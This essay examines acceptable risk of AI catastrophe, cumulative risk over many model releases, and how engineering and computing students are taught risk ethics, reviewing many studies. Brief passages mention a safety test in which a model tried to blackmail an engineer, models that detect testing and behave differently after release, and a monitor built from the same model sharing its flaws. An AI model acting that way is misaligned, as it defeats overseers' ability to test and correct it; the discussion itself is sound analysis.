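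Häggström reports a different reason for the figure, that humanity faces many other threats and AI might save it from them. This is closer to what Aaronson wrote in a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. This 2% is his forecast of the risk, while the Faust parameter is the most risk he would accept. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson joked that he had reached the forecast by a "rigorous Bayesian methodology", taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends might consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might consider sane.

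A 2% chance of killing 8 billion people means 160 million expected deaths. Satisfying curiosity is a terrible reason to accept that risk, and protection from other threats is a much better one. If AI would lower the risk of extinction from war and disease by three percentage points and add two points of its own, accepting it would make humanity safer. But the 2% would then be acceptable only because of the three-point reduction, and someone has to provide evidence for that reduction.

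A Faust parameter is also a personal judgment. Aaronson can decide how much risk he would accept for knowledge, but a company that adopted his figure would impose that risk on people who would accept none.

### Two per cent, again and again

Häggström also warns against using the figure as a limit for each release. If 2% is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every model from every competitor. After a few dozen releases, he writes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release has a probability p of causing a catastrophe and the risks are independent, the probability that at least one of n releases does so is

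1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Risk per release | Total risk after 35 releases | Releases until catastrophe is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.35% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0035% | about 690,000 |

Aaronson's definition doesn't have this problem, because he asked what risk he would accept for the whole project of getting answers from AI. A total risk of 2%, spread evenly over 35 releases, allows each release a risk of about 1 in 1,700.

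The calculation also depends heavily on whether the risks of different releases are independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a certain way of building AI is deadly, in which case the first release kills everyone, and a 98% chance that it is harmless. After 35 releases the total risk is still 2%, because if the first release is harmless, so are the rest. Real releases probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Selling the same model again with a new interface adds little danger. But if each model is much more capable than the last, having survived its predecessors is weak evidence that it is safe, and its risk may be higher than theirs. Häggström's total of one half is therefore more a warning about the method than a forecast.

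### One release or the whole series

Vredenburgh, replying to Cappelen and colleagues' *AI Survival Stories*, argues that whether precaution stops risks from building up like this depends on how many decisions people consider together. A new model judged alone adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so a precautionary principle will probably permit it and may even favour it. But all the decisions to build and release advanced AI, judged together, could carry enough risk to call for restraint. The principle doesn't specify which way to judge them. The town councils that each approved the same chemical were in a similar position, though they were ignoring the risk and a cautious regulator would be trying to prevent it.

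Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge AI over too short a period, as they have with climate change.

In *Time for caution*, Thoma (2022) argues that a precautionary principle must apply to a series of decisions over time, because serious risks usually accumulate. But such a principle also makes it easy to put off acting. A vague limit can allow one release after another, the same problem that arose with CERN's collider. People also tend to ignore risks they have already survived.

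Suppose the directors set a total limit of 1%, and each release carries a risk of 0.1%. After ten safe releases they have reached the limit. One director argues that those ten risks are over and that the next release is no more dangerous than the first was. He is right, but the same argument could be made after every ten releases, so a company that accepts it has no limit on its total risk.

The board could instead ask whether it would accept the total risk of all the releases it plans for the next ten years. This ignores past luck, as the director wants, but still counts the releases together. However, someone has to choose ten years rather than two or fifty, and a board that wants to go ahead will be tempted to choose two.

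### When the damage itself builds up

So far this section has treated each release as a separate chance of catastrophe, with a safe release having no effect on later risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk, which doesn't fit that assumption. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt existential catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

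For example, AI-generated falsehoods might erode trust in elections and public health advice, while automated attacks make banks and power grids less reliable. A drought or minor war that a healthy society could have survived might then cause several of these systems to fail together. Kasirzadeh thinks this view can reconcile people who worry about extinction with those who worry about the social harms of present AI, since enough of those harms could lead to a catastrophe.

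Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades, banks kept smaller and smaller cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure was bad enough to prompt stricter rules until reserves were too low across the whole system. A serious accident might persuade governments to restrict a decisive risk in time, but there may be no such warning when a system weakens slowly.

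Adding up each model's probability of causing a catastrophe misses this danger almost entirely, because no model would cause it alone. Vredenburgh suggests something like central banks' stress tests, which simulate a sudden shock to check whether banks could absorb it. A government could similarly test whether hospitals would keep working if the AI services they rely on failed for a week.

The comparison with banking supports only part of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. It shows that small weaknesses can accumulate unnoticed and cause a disaster, but economies have recovered from financial crises. The evidence that AI could do damage from which no society would ever recover is much weaker.

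### Dividing up a limited amount of risk

For decisive risks, a government could set a total budget and divide it among releases, much as aviation regulators divided theirs among possible failures. If it would tolerate a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe over ten years and expected 200 releases of powerful models, each release could carry a risk of about 1 in 200,000. Testing couldn't confirm that a model's risk is that low. A developer could also present one dangerous upgrade as five small ones, each within the limit.

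Separate budgets for each company would not work either. If five companies each keep their own total risk to 1%, the world faces a risk of nearly 5%. Companies acknowledge that they depend on one another for safety. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society only if other organizations offer similar protection.

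A single authority could keep one account for all developers, but it would need power over companies in rival countries. It would also make everyone depend on the same estimates, so if its experts overlooked a danger, they would overlook it in every release. Anterola and colleagues propose something more modest, a shared minimum standard that outsiders could audit now and that an authority could enforce if governments ever create one.

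Another option is to limit the risk per year, as nuclear regulators do. Developers would then gain nothing by splitting up releases, but the total risk could still become large. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the risk over a century is about 9.5%. Yearly limits suit a reactor, which poses roughly the same danger every year until it closes. The danger from AI may be concentrated in the move to systems more capable than people. Developers could then meet a yearly limit by spreading that move over more years, which would make the move safer only if they used the time to learn something. The authority would also have to count the risk from models released in earlier years, because nobody can recall published weights.

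An authority can control the number of releases even if it can't measure the risk of any of them. If the risks are small and independent, halving the number of releases roughly halves the total risk, whatever the risk of each one. But companies might respond by putting more changes into each release. If the directors saved up a year's improvements for a single release, that release might endanger people more than four smaller ones would have, and the directors would have lost three chances to notice a fault.

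## What engineering and computing students learn about risk

Someone at an AI company has to estimate how dangerous its model is, identify who would bear the danger, and tell the directors if the danger looks too great. Most people who do this work will have studied engineering or computer science, and the two subjects prepare them very differently. Engineering teachers have taught about risk for decades and borrowed a good deal from Hansson. Computing students usually have to take at most one general ethics course, and AI ethics courses mostly deal with harms other than catastrophe.

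### Risk in the textbooks

*Engineering Ethics: Concepts and Cases*, a widely used American textbook by Charles Harris and colleagues, contrasts two ideas of acceptable risk. Risk experts typically accept a risk if the expected benefits at least match the expected harm. Members of the public also want to know whether the people at risk agreed to it or received compensation, and whether the risk is fairly distributed. The contrast introduces students to a simple form of the dispute over the weighing principle.

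*Ethics, Technology, and Engineering* (2011), by the Dutch philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Lambert Royakkers, pays more attention to design. It covers the safety factor, the ratio between the load a structure can bear and the load its designer expects. If a crane hook will lift at most ten tonnes, an engineer who uses a safety factor of three makes it strong enough for thirty. The extra strength helps even if the overload has a cause nobody thought of, such as a mislabelled crate, whereas a calculated probability of failure covers only the causes included in the calculation. This is one reason Hansson and Neelke Doorn, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, see safety factors and probability calculations as complementary.

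Van de Poel and Royakkers also discuss informed consent, fair distribution, precaution and the idea, from an earlier textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, that engineering is a social experiment. Engineers can't find every hazard in a laboratory, so the first people who use a new technology, or live near it, are in effect taking part in an experiment. Engineers therefore owe them some of what a medical researcher owes her subjects, including honest information and a readiness to stop if something goes wrong. This comparison and the principle of informed consent are both weakest when people can't opt out, as when a new chemical plant is built in their town.

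In *Ethics and Engineering* (2021), Behnam Taebi, another Delft philosopher, distinguishes whether people accept a risk from whether it is ethically acceptable. A poor town might welcome a waste dump because it needs the jobs, but the arrangement could still be unfair.

### One engineer's conduct and everybody's choices

In 2001 the engineering ethicist Joseph Herkert distinguished microethics, the conduct of individual engineers, from macroethics, the responsibilities of the whole profession and society's choices about technology. An engineer faces a microethical question when her manager asks her to leave a failed pressure test out of a report. Whether a country should allow small nuclear reactors near its cities is a macroethical question, and no engineer can settle it by behaving well. In the release case, every engineer could report every test honestly and the company could still release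 a model that nobody should have allowed it to release.

Safety factors and the duty to warn a superior are mostly matters of individual conduct, whereas acceptable risk and precaution are mostly matters of public choice. Teachers seem to have leaned towards individual conduct. *Ethical Risk Management Education in Engineering* (2017), a review led by Yoann Guntzburger, covers 135 articles from 21 journals, published between 1980 and March 2016. The articles mentioned risk management mostly as an anecdote or example in discussions of ethics, and generally treated it as an ethical duty that engineers fulfil by rational and technical methods.

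On that view, an engineer who has done the calculation properly has done her duty and need not ask whether the neighbours should have to live with the risk. A few articles were more critical. The review is a decade old and covers published work on teaching, which may differ from what happened in classrooms.

### Delft's programme

Delft is a good place to look for better teaching about risk, because risk ethics is one of the three main strands of its ethics research and teaching. *How to Teach Engineering Ethics?* (van Grunsven, Marin and colleagues, 2021) describes the programme from the inside. Its philosophers reject the view that technology is neutral until somebody uses it. They also teach that the concepts of risk and safety contain value judgments, so an engineer makes a moral choice when she decides what is safe enough.

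For about twenty years, Delft mainly taught ethics in separate courses designed for each engineering degree. In some classes, students re-enact the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which shows them that the outcome depended on more than one brave or negligent engineer. In other classes, they work through a risk-cost-benefit analysis and look for moral assumptions hidden in the figures.

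More recently, Delft has moved much of this teaching into ordinary technical courses. Since September 2016, every new student in the civil engineering bachelor's degree has had to complete ethics exercises throughout the degree. In a hydrology course, for example, each student represents one group affected by a large dam, identifies what that group values and defends its position in a debate. Master's students can take a whole course on the ethics of technological risks, but it is one of six ethics courses, including ones on water and robotics, so students may never take it unless their degree requires it.

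The exercises at first relied on students' moral intuitions and included little theory, partly because the engineering lecturers teaching them knew little of it. Anecdotally, many students wanted more theory. Van Grunsven and colleagues report that the programme did well in an accreditation review, but they don't measure whether graduates reason better about risk. A student might argue well on behalf of a village that a dam would flood and still not know how to compare the loss of the village with a small chance that the dam will burst.

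### The European handbook

A newer account, Lucas and Martin's *Risk Analysis and Risk Management Skills* (2026), appears in a handbook for engineering teachers by SEFI, the European Society for Engineering Education. It starts with standard industrial methods. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part could fail and the effects of each failure. In fault tree analysis, which is used in nuclear engineering, they trace an accident back to its possible causes. Students often like fault trees because the method produces numbers.

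These methods help least when nobody knows what could go wrong. Lucas and Martin point out that many of them assume known ways of failing and a system with clear boundaries, so they can miss dangers that arise from interactions. Experienced engineers can partly make up for this by drawing on memories of earlier failures, which students lack.

The chapter therefore teaches students to sort problems into risk, uncertainty and "deep uncertainty", which is close to what Hansson calls great uncertainty. Its examples are a steel bridge, a new material whose fatigue properties nobody has tested, and how people will travel several decades from now. Students then choose methods that suit the category.

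Hansson's influence is clearest in a programme at University College London. Students receive an engineering scenario and identify who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides. They then judge whether the arrangement is fair. One of the tools they use is based on the premise that each person has a right not to have risks imposed by others. Taken literally, this premise would require students to object even to ordinary activities that put others at slight risk. The chapter doesn't discuss this difficulty, which is known as the problem of paralysis.

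King's College London teaches students about risk over three years. They begin with the risk that users will dislike a product, then study technical failures and environmental damage, and finally keep a register of the risks in their own projects. This probably makes thinking about risk a habit. But a student could keep an excellent register without asking whether the project should go ahead.

In their chapter, published on 26 August 2026, Lucas and Martin say that existing tools only partly address new kinds of risk, including those that AI has introduced. They suggest having students evaluate an AI system whose social consequences are unknown, but they don't work through such a case or discuss AI catastrophe. They also recommend the precautionary principle where serious harm is plausible, but they don't give students a way to distinguish plausible harms from merely conceivable ones. Hansson's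 tests for mere possibility arguments would provide a way to do this.

The chapter gives advice to teachers but reports no trial of the methods it recommends. It mentions that students often find risk abstract, procedural or boring, which makes it harder to teach. They respond strongly to dramatic disasters but have trouble imagining themselves in the position of the people involved.

### What studies of engineering students found

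Guntzburger also studied students directly. With Pauchant and Tanguy, he analysed questionnaire answers from 200 students at a major Canadian engineering school (*Empowering Engineering Students in Ethical Risk Management*, 2019). They wanted to know how training had shaped the students' views of the ethical side of risk management, such as the role of emotions and the existence of several legitimate perspectives on one risk. The main concept was self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do something.

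The students didn't fit the stereotype of the engineer, but the results suggested that their education might not be empowering them to deal with ethical questions about risk. The researchers then ran active-learning workshops with 34 chemical engineering students and evaluated the workshops through group interviews and questionnaires. The workshops motivated students to engage with the ethics of risk, "at least in the short run", and made them reflect on what it means to be an engineer.

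The survey covered one school, and the workshops covered a few dozen volunteers or classmates in one field, so their results don't support broad generalizations. The studies also didn't measure good judgment directly. Self-efficacy matters, because an engineer who doubts her competence may keep quiet when she sees a problem. But a student can leave a workshop much more confident and still multiply the failure rates of three valves as if they were independent, when a single fire could destroy all three.

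### Do computing students learn any of this?

AI developers hire many computer scientists, who may never have read an engineering ethics textbook. *The AI Policy Module* (2025) reports that computer science students usually have to take only a general computing ethics course, if their university offers one at all. It suggests that ethics teaching may therefore reach fewer students, and in less depth, than people had thought.

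The official guidelines are more demanding than this. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (2025), a review of ethics requirements in computer science degrees, quotes the criteria in force in early 2025 from ABET, which accredits American degrees. These required universities to cover the "local and global impacts" of computing on individuals, organizations and society. The 2023 model curriculum from three professional bodies, the ACM, the IEEE and the AAAI, makes the ethics of AI a core requirement. A department could probably satisfy either document with a few classes on bias and privacy. An instructor could add a class on catastrophic risk, but neither document requires one.

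Few courses about AI include much ethics of any kind. Aljedaani and Parthasarathy (2026), in *How AI Ethics is Taught*, examined 955 syllabi for AI-related courses at top American universities and found AI ethics in 83 of them (about 9%). Most of those courses gave it one or two sessions. Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, found it in 75 of 3,395 Indian syllabi (about 2%), and about 60% of those 75 courses covered it in a single session. The Indian figure is lower partly because that review included computing courses of every kind. Both reviews relied on publicly available syllabi, and lecturers may well discuss topics that their syllabi omit.

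### What AI ethics courses cover

The courses that do teach AI ethics concentrate on harms AI is already causing. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) maps six courses, all of which cover bias, privacy, misinformation, surveillance, job losses and gaps in accountability. *'The World of AI'* (Siddharth, Prince and colleagues, 2025) describes a first-year course at Plaksha University in India that has one module on the environment, one on bias and privacy, and one on jobs.

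*Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) gives the best count of how often longer-term dangers appear in AI ethics syllabi. Hooper collected 24 university syllabi from 2023 to 2025 and sorted their topics into four groups.

| Group | Typical topics | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present and near-future AI | Algorithmic bias, predictive policing, AI in schools | 127 | 45% |
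| Practical guidance | Principles of fairness, checklists for responsible AI | 93 | 33% |
| Lasting foundations | Utilitarianism, Kantian ethics | 56 | 20% |
| The distant future | AI with general human-level ability, the singularity | 9 | 3% |

Courses averaged about twelve topics each, so future-oriented topics came up less than once for every two courses. Environmental harm was equally rare, with nine mentions across all four groups. The figures are only a rough guide to how often catastrophe comes up, because a class on terrorists using today's models to design a pathogen would probably belong in the first group, and a class on general human-level AI might be about robot rights. Hooper also coded the syllabi herself, with a second scholar checking her decisions.

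Mittal and colleagues found "AI safety and robustness" in about twelve (16%) of the 75 courses they studied. This topic covers reliability, secure behaviour and resistance to inputs designed to fool a system, not catastrophe. Some courses also mention value misalignment as a concern about generative AI. The paper's background section mentions existential threats and a safety test in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer, but its list of what students learn has no category for catastrophic risk.

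These courses may neglect catastrophe partly because the research literature is split the same way. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares AI ethics and AI safety papers and finds that only the safety papers use words referring to catastrophic risks. Effects on workers and the environment appear much more in the ethics papers. An instructor who draws her reading list from AI ethics alone will find little about catastrophe.

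The search terms reviewers use also affect what they find. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, found some of their 24 American syllabi by searching for phrases such as "fairness in AI course syllabus". A collection made this way will contain a lot about fairness. A search for AI ethics courses could miss a separate course on AI safety, so the reviews may underestimate how many students hear about catastrophe somewhere in their degree.

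Some ethics courses cover AI catastrophe. At HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, a 2024–25 computing course includes the question of what ethical frameworks people need to avoid extinction. It covers superintelligence as well as fairness, disinformation and jobs, so an instructor can evidently fit present and future harms into one course. But a course can cover extinction without teaching students how to reason about a small or disputed probability of it. None of these reviews includes a count of the courses that teach the ethics of risk.

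### Whether the teaching works

Teachers usually report that students learn something. *Ethics in AI Engineering Education* (Perez-Medina, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of AI ethics teaching in universities, and 20 of them reported improvements. Only five used a control group, and only seven stated which philosophical approach to ethics they used. In one of the 25, students explored a database of real AI failures. Two-thirds said this made them more motivated to study responsible AI, and they came to place more importance on safety.

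Hillis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in *AI ethics education*, searched more widely, screening more than 50,000 records and keeping 43 studies. They found the same concentration on bias, fairness and privacy. Researchers most often evaluated courses by asking students what they thought they had learned, and rarely checked whether students behaved differently afterwards.

The 168 students in the Plaksha course improved on all five measures. On one of them, proposing a way for AI to correct a problem, the average rose from 5 to 9 out of 10. But the first score came from an individual survey and the second from a group presentation marked by an outside evaluator, so some of the improvement could reflect the change in test. Siddharth and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group and didn't follow the students after the course.

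A more careful study found a much smaller effect. Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari (2025), in *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, added ethics to a graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder. In one assignment, students built a model to predict from recorded job interviews whether a candidate was worth hiring, then discussed what could go wrong if an employer used it. Before and after the course, students rated the same 28 statements about AI ethics and wrote short essays about difficult cases.

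Their ratings did not change significantly. The average depth of their essays rose from 1.4 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 3, a small but statistically significant increase. Only 33 students completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group, so something else may have caused the improvement. Still, writing the essays was closer to what a company would need from these students than rating their confidence, because the students had to work out for themselves what might go wrong. The cases they wrote about included medical diagnosis and hiring, where developers can usually discover and correct their mistakes.

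## Whether these tools carry students to AI catastrophe

An engineer who studied risk at Delft or University College London and now works on the release would know to ask who bears the danger and to distrust probabilities that look too precise. Her training might already cover a danger like extinction, mislead her about it, or prepare her for it only partly. Hardly anyone has argued directly for any of these views, though several authors supply parts of the argument.

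### Why her training might be enough

The first rule of professional engineering ethics is to protect the public's safety, health and welfare, and this applies to an AI model as much as to a dam. An engineer who sorts people by their role in the risk will quickly notice how many have no part in the decision. If she is unsure how the model could fail, she will want a safety margin, an independent check and a way to stop it.

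Some technical lessons also carry over well. Suppose the company relies on three safeguards: it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, a second model monitors the first, and human reviewers read whatever the monitor flags. If each safeguard fails one time in a hundred, multiplying the three rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three fail. But if the company built the monitor from a copy of the same model, both may have the same flaw, and the reviewers never see what the monitor misses. The true figure could be close to one in a hundred. A student who understands why a single fire can destroy three valves could spot this problem without knowing much about AI.

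In *Teaching a Course on AI Ethics as Part of Engineering/CS Curricula*, Green describes an elective that nearly puts this answer into practice. His students at Santa Clara University's engineering school apply concepts such as duty, justice, risk and harm to AI, and superintelligence is one of the 16 topics they cover in ten weeks. Green reports that student feedback suggests the course has quite an impact, but the students chose it because the subject already interested them. He doesn't claim that the usual concepts are enough for judging a risk of extinction, so that stronger claim is a reconstruction.

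Engineers have also dealt with a global danger. In *Engineering Existential Risks*, a paper for the American Society for Engineering Education, Mitcham (2021) recalls that chemical engineers invented Freon, learned that it was destroying the ozone layer, and developed a replacement. Governments still had to agree to the Montreal Protocol in 1987 before the replacement could solve the problem. Mitcham complains that philosophers of existential risk write about "technology" and hardly mention the engineers who make it. He thinks engineers should see themselves as people who both create and reduce such risks.

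The ozone case is encouraging but a limited guide to AI catastrophe, because scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer while there was still time to reverse it. The duty to protect the public would make an engineer care about a model's release, but it wouldn't help her tell whether the model is dangerous.

### Why it might mislead her

Hansson wrote in 2005 that risk analysis had little to contribute to the debate about nanotechnology. Analysts developed its methods for well-defined dangers from well-known technologies, such as a bomb that might explode by accident. When nobody knows whether a device can exist, analysts have no events to estimate probabilities for. He thought philosophers who study the structure of arguments could help more.

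Applying this to AI is a reconstruction, and it fits only partly because developers can test the AI models they sell. But there are no failure statistics for human extinction, and no one would be left to investigate the accident and improve the next design.

An engineer may also read too much into test results. If one valve in a hundred were faulty, 300 valves picked at random would all pass only about 5% of the time, so 300 passes are good evidence that fewer than one in a hundred is faulty. This works because a valve behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. An AI model that can detect testing might pass 300 tests and still behave differently after release. A student who knows the statistics well but not this difference could be more confident in the model than a student who knows neither.

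Professional ethics also concentrates on microethics, and a company can replace an engineer who refuses to work on the release. Mitcham discusses the philosopher Michael Davis's argument that engineers, as engineers, can plan only a little further ahead than they can expect suitable engineers to be around to manage the result. Davis puts this at two or three generations, so he thinks engineers should refuse to work on a project like the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository, whose designers had to plan for a far longer period.

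This time limit would do nothing about a model that could cause a catastrophe within a month. Davis's reason for the limit still applies rather well, since extinction would leave no engineers to manage anything. But the same reason would rule out any project with the slightest chance of extinction, which is the problem with an absolute ban.

Critics of existential-risk research have a different worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in a study published in April 2025. According to the University of Zurich, people remained concerned about present dangers even after reading apocalyptic warnings. The study had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. This is good evidence about what people worry about, but class time is limited.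 If a course has one session on AI ethics and the lecturer spends it on extinction, the students won't have a class on bias.

### What researchers could learn from ordinary risk assessment

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that researchers who study existential risk have paid too little attention to risk analysis, which is nearly the opposite of claiming that risk analysis misleads people about catastrophe. Most books on existential risk list hazards, such as engineered pandemics, asteroids and AI, and discuss whether each could kill everyone. Specialists in climate and disaster risk divide the problem differently.

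| Part of the risk | What it could mean in the release case |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model's dangerous abilities, or aims its developers didn't intend |
| Exposure | The people and systems the model can reach, such as power grids |
| Vulnerability | Hospitals that can no longer work without AI services |
| Response | What the company and governments do about the danger, including things that make it worse |

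A moderate volcanic eruption can do disproportionate damage if it disrupts infrastructure that many countries depend on. A researcher who ranks volcanoes only by eruption size will miss this. Similarly, a company that asks only how capable its model is might overlook a cheap precaution, such as helping hospitals keep a manual backup.

Books about extinction most often neglect the last row of the table. Cremer and Kemp give the example of Bostrom's discussion of using extreme surveillance to protect against dangerous technologies. An authoritarian government could take over that surveillance. They also ask why researchers who expect most of the danger to come from new technology so seldom consider stopping it. Some researchers assume that nobody can stop it, but a 1976 treaty seems to have curbed research on weather modification for military use.

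Like other critics of precise-looking probabilities, they distrust expected-value calculations, which they think can also hide a personal view of what matters. They want researchers to separate the study of how a catastrophe could happen from the question of which futures are worth having, and they want the public to have more say over which risks to take.

A student could apply this approach to the release straight away. It works less well for misalignment, because a misaligned model, unlike a volcano, might look for the weakest point in a power grid. Cremer and Kemp, writing five years before the incidents of 2026, also considered the case for extinction from AI very speculative.

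### What students would need to add

Cremer and Kemp come closest to defending the middle answer, that ordinary tools help but are not enough. They write about researchers, though, so applying their argument to students is again a reconstruction.

Students would first have to learn how developers make AI models. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's answers score well, whereas an engineer designing a valve decides what each part is for. The model may score well for reasons its developers never intended. Students would also have to practise reasoning about risk without frequency data, for example by asking which estimates would change a decision and what evidence could distinguish between them.

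The effects of competition would also be new to many students. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that its own is safe enough to sell. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is about 67%. Even if all five are careful, whether a dangerous model is released depends on the most optimistic company.

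A little evidence suggests that knowledge of AI safety matters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and that those who knew least about them worried least about catastrophe. This may be because ignorance makes people complacent, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about the subject.

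| Tool | What it contributes to the release case | Where it fails | What students must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect the public | A reason to speak up that outranks loyalty to the company | One engineer's refusal may change nothing | How competition and regulation affect the decision |
| Asking who decides, benefits and is exposed | Attention to the billions who have no say | No measure of how serious the danger is | What the model can do, and who can use it |
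| Expected value | A comparison of deaths from release with deaths from delay | The probability may be a guess | Working with ranges and break-even points |
| Ignoring very small risks | A way to keep far-fetched stories off the agenda | Nobody can yet show that this risk is small enough | What safety tests can and can't establish |
| Consent | An objection that doesn't depend on the figures | Nobody can opt out | How people make collective decisions across borders |
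| Precaution | A reason to act before there is proof | Delay costs lives too | Estimating what people would learn by waiting |
| Tests for mere possibility arguments | A way to tell evidence from speculation | The evidence covers only some of the steps to extinction | Recent findings on how AI systems behave |
| Fault trees | A search for flaws that several safeguards share | Nobody can list every way the model might fail | How developers train models, and why behaviour in tests can mislead |
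| Acceptance criteria | A stated limit on the risk | The total can grow while each release stays within the limit | Counting all releases, including competitors' |

### Attempts to teach the subject

Rossmann's *Engineering a Catastrophe* describes a weekly 90-minute seminar for first-year students at Rutgers University. About half of the 20 or so students were engineers. The students studied several disasters with a common cause instead of one at a time. One session covered accidents involving the transport of pure oxygen in spacecraft and aircraft, and then the lithium batteries that aircraft carry today. Before each discussion, students wrote answers to two questions, one about society and one about an engineer's own choices.

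For the final paper, students analysed a catastrophe that the class had not discussed, such as the swine flu pandemic. Average scores for applying risk assessment rose from 1.6 to 4.1 out of 5, and for understanding ethical concepts from 2.1 to 4.3. But the early scores came from a short piece about cheating in exams and the later ones from a detailed paper on a disaster. Rossmann also reports no comparison group. The seminar wasn't about AI, though its method would suit the subject.

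Other attempts have been much shorter. A professor who taught AI ethics, mostly to graduate engineers, asked Aryeh Englander to give a two-hour guest lecture on "AI apocalypse" scenarios, probably as the last class of the semester. The students had already covered privacy, bias, autonomous weapons and races to the bottom, in which competitors keep lowering their standards. When Englander asked online what to include, one reader suggested also covering objections, such as the fact that the predicted date for human-level AI keeps moving back. He had little time to prepare and expected to set no homework, so the lecture could introduce the argument but give students little of the practice they need to learn to evaluate it.

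### Whether reasoning carries over to new cases

Students often recognize a danger only when somebody names it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, asked 139 students, mostly in computer science and data science, to rate twelve named risks of AI. The students also rated ten uses of AI whose dangers the survey didn't mention, such as a platform that ranks job applicants. They were much more worried about the named risks. Those who specialized in AI rated the named risks higher than other students did, but saw less risk in the ten uses and were more willing to adopt them.

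Part of this gap may be reasonable, since a student can think bias is a serious problem and still trust a particular platform. The survey also didn't ask about extinction. But if students overlook bias in a hiring tool unless somebody mentions it, a lecturer shouldn't assume they will think of catastrophe when they read about a new product.

Teaching might help with this. *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) compared 67 students from a technology ethics course with 315 similar students at the same American university. The course covered long-term threats from AI, among other topics. All the students read about products without being told of their ethical problems, and those from the course were more aware that the products raised moral issues. They also expressed stronger intentions to seek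 out people with different perspectives. However, they had chosen the course, and only about half of those enrolled took part in the study, so they may have differed from the other students from the start.

The best evidence that training can last comes from a business school in Paris. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, had students play a detective video game that taught them to look for evidence against their own beliefs. In a separate class, with a different lecturer and no warning, the students decided whether a racing team should enter a race on a cold day. The case copied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. A graph of the races in which the engine had failed showed no clear link between failure and temperature. Students could see that the engine would almost certainly fail only if they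 compared this graph with a second one showing races without a failure.

Of the students who had not yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had. The published version, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, describes this as a 19% reduction. The benefit was not significantly smaller for students who had played six or seven weeks earlier. This is impressive for a game that takes less than two hours, though most of the trained students still made the wrong choice. The racing case also differs from the release in having a known right answer.

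How a lecturer uses cases matters too. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) found in *Learning and Transfer* that people learned negotiation strategies much better by comparing two cases than by studying them separately. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 1999), business students who drew an analogy between two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy from the cases in their own negotiations.

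Emotion can also help. Thiel, Connelly and colleagues (2011), in *Case-Based Knowledge and Ethics Education*, gave 126 graduate students cases about research misconduct. Students whose cases described the characters' feelings remembered more and applied the principles better to new dilemmas, though they faced those dilemmas in the same session as the cases. A vivid story about extinction might, however, make it seem more likely than the evidence suggests.

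No published study seems to have tested whether training in risk ethics improves students' reasoning about AI catastrophe. Nobody knows how long the benefits of more general AI courses last, either. *From Understanding to Creation* (2026) describes a George Mason University course in which students from any subject learn to build and evaluate AI systems, but does not establish whether their skills persist beyond the semester.

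### Do people notice how large the harm is?

People who can calculate expected value may still not apply it to extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) gave American adults 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with practice problems such as one about a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. About 85% solved at least two of the three problems. The researchers then told participants to use the method on human extinction.

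The training made no difference to how much priority participants gave to preventing extinction compared with issues such as healthcare, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century to 5%, compared with 12% among people without it. Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the method to extinction. Participants may also have already been reasoning in roughly this way, or had fixed priorities. The lower estimates aren't necessarily a failure either, since nobody knows the right figure.

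Another of their experiments shows more clearly that people have trouble with scale. Participants said how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority, and their median answer was 20%. Other participants first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people, and their median answer for extinction was 9.5%. But the world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. Someone who counts every death equally and would make a 10% risk to the city the top priority should do the same for a 1-in-80,000 risk to everyone.

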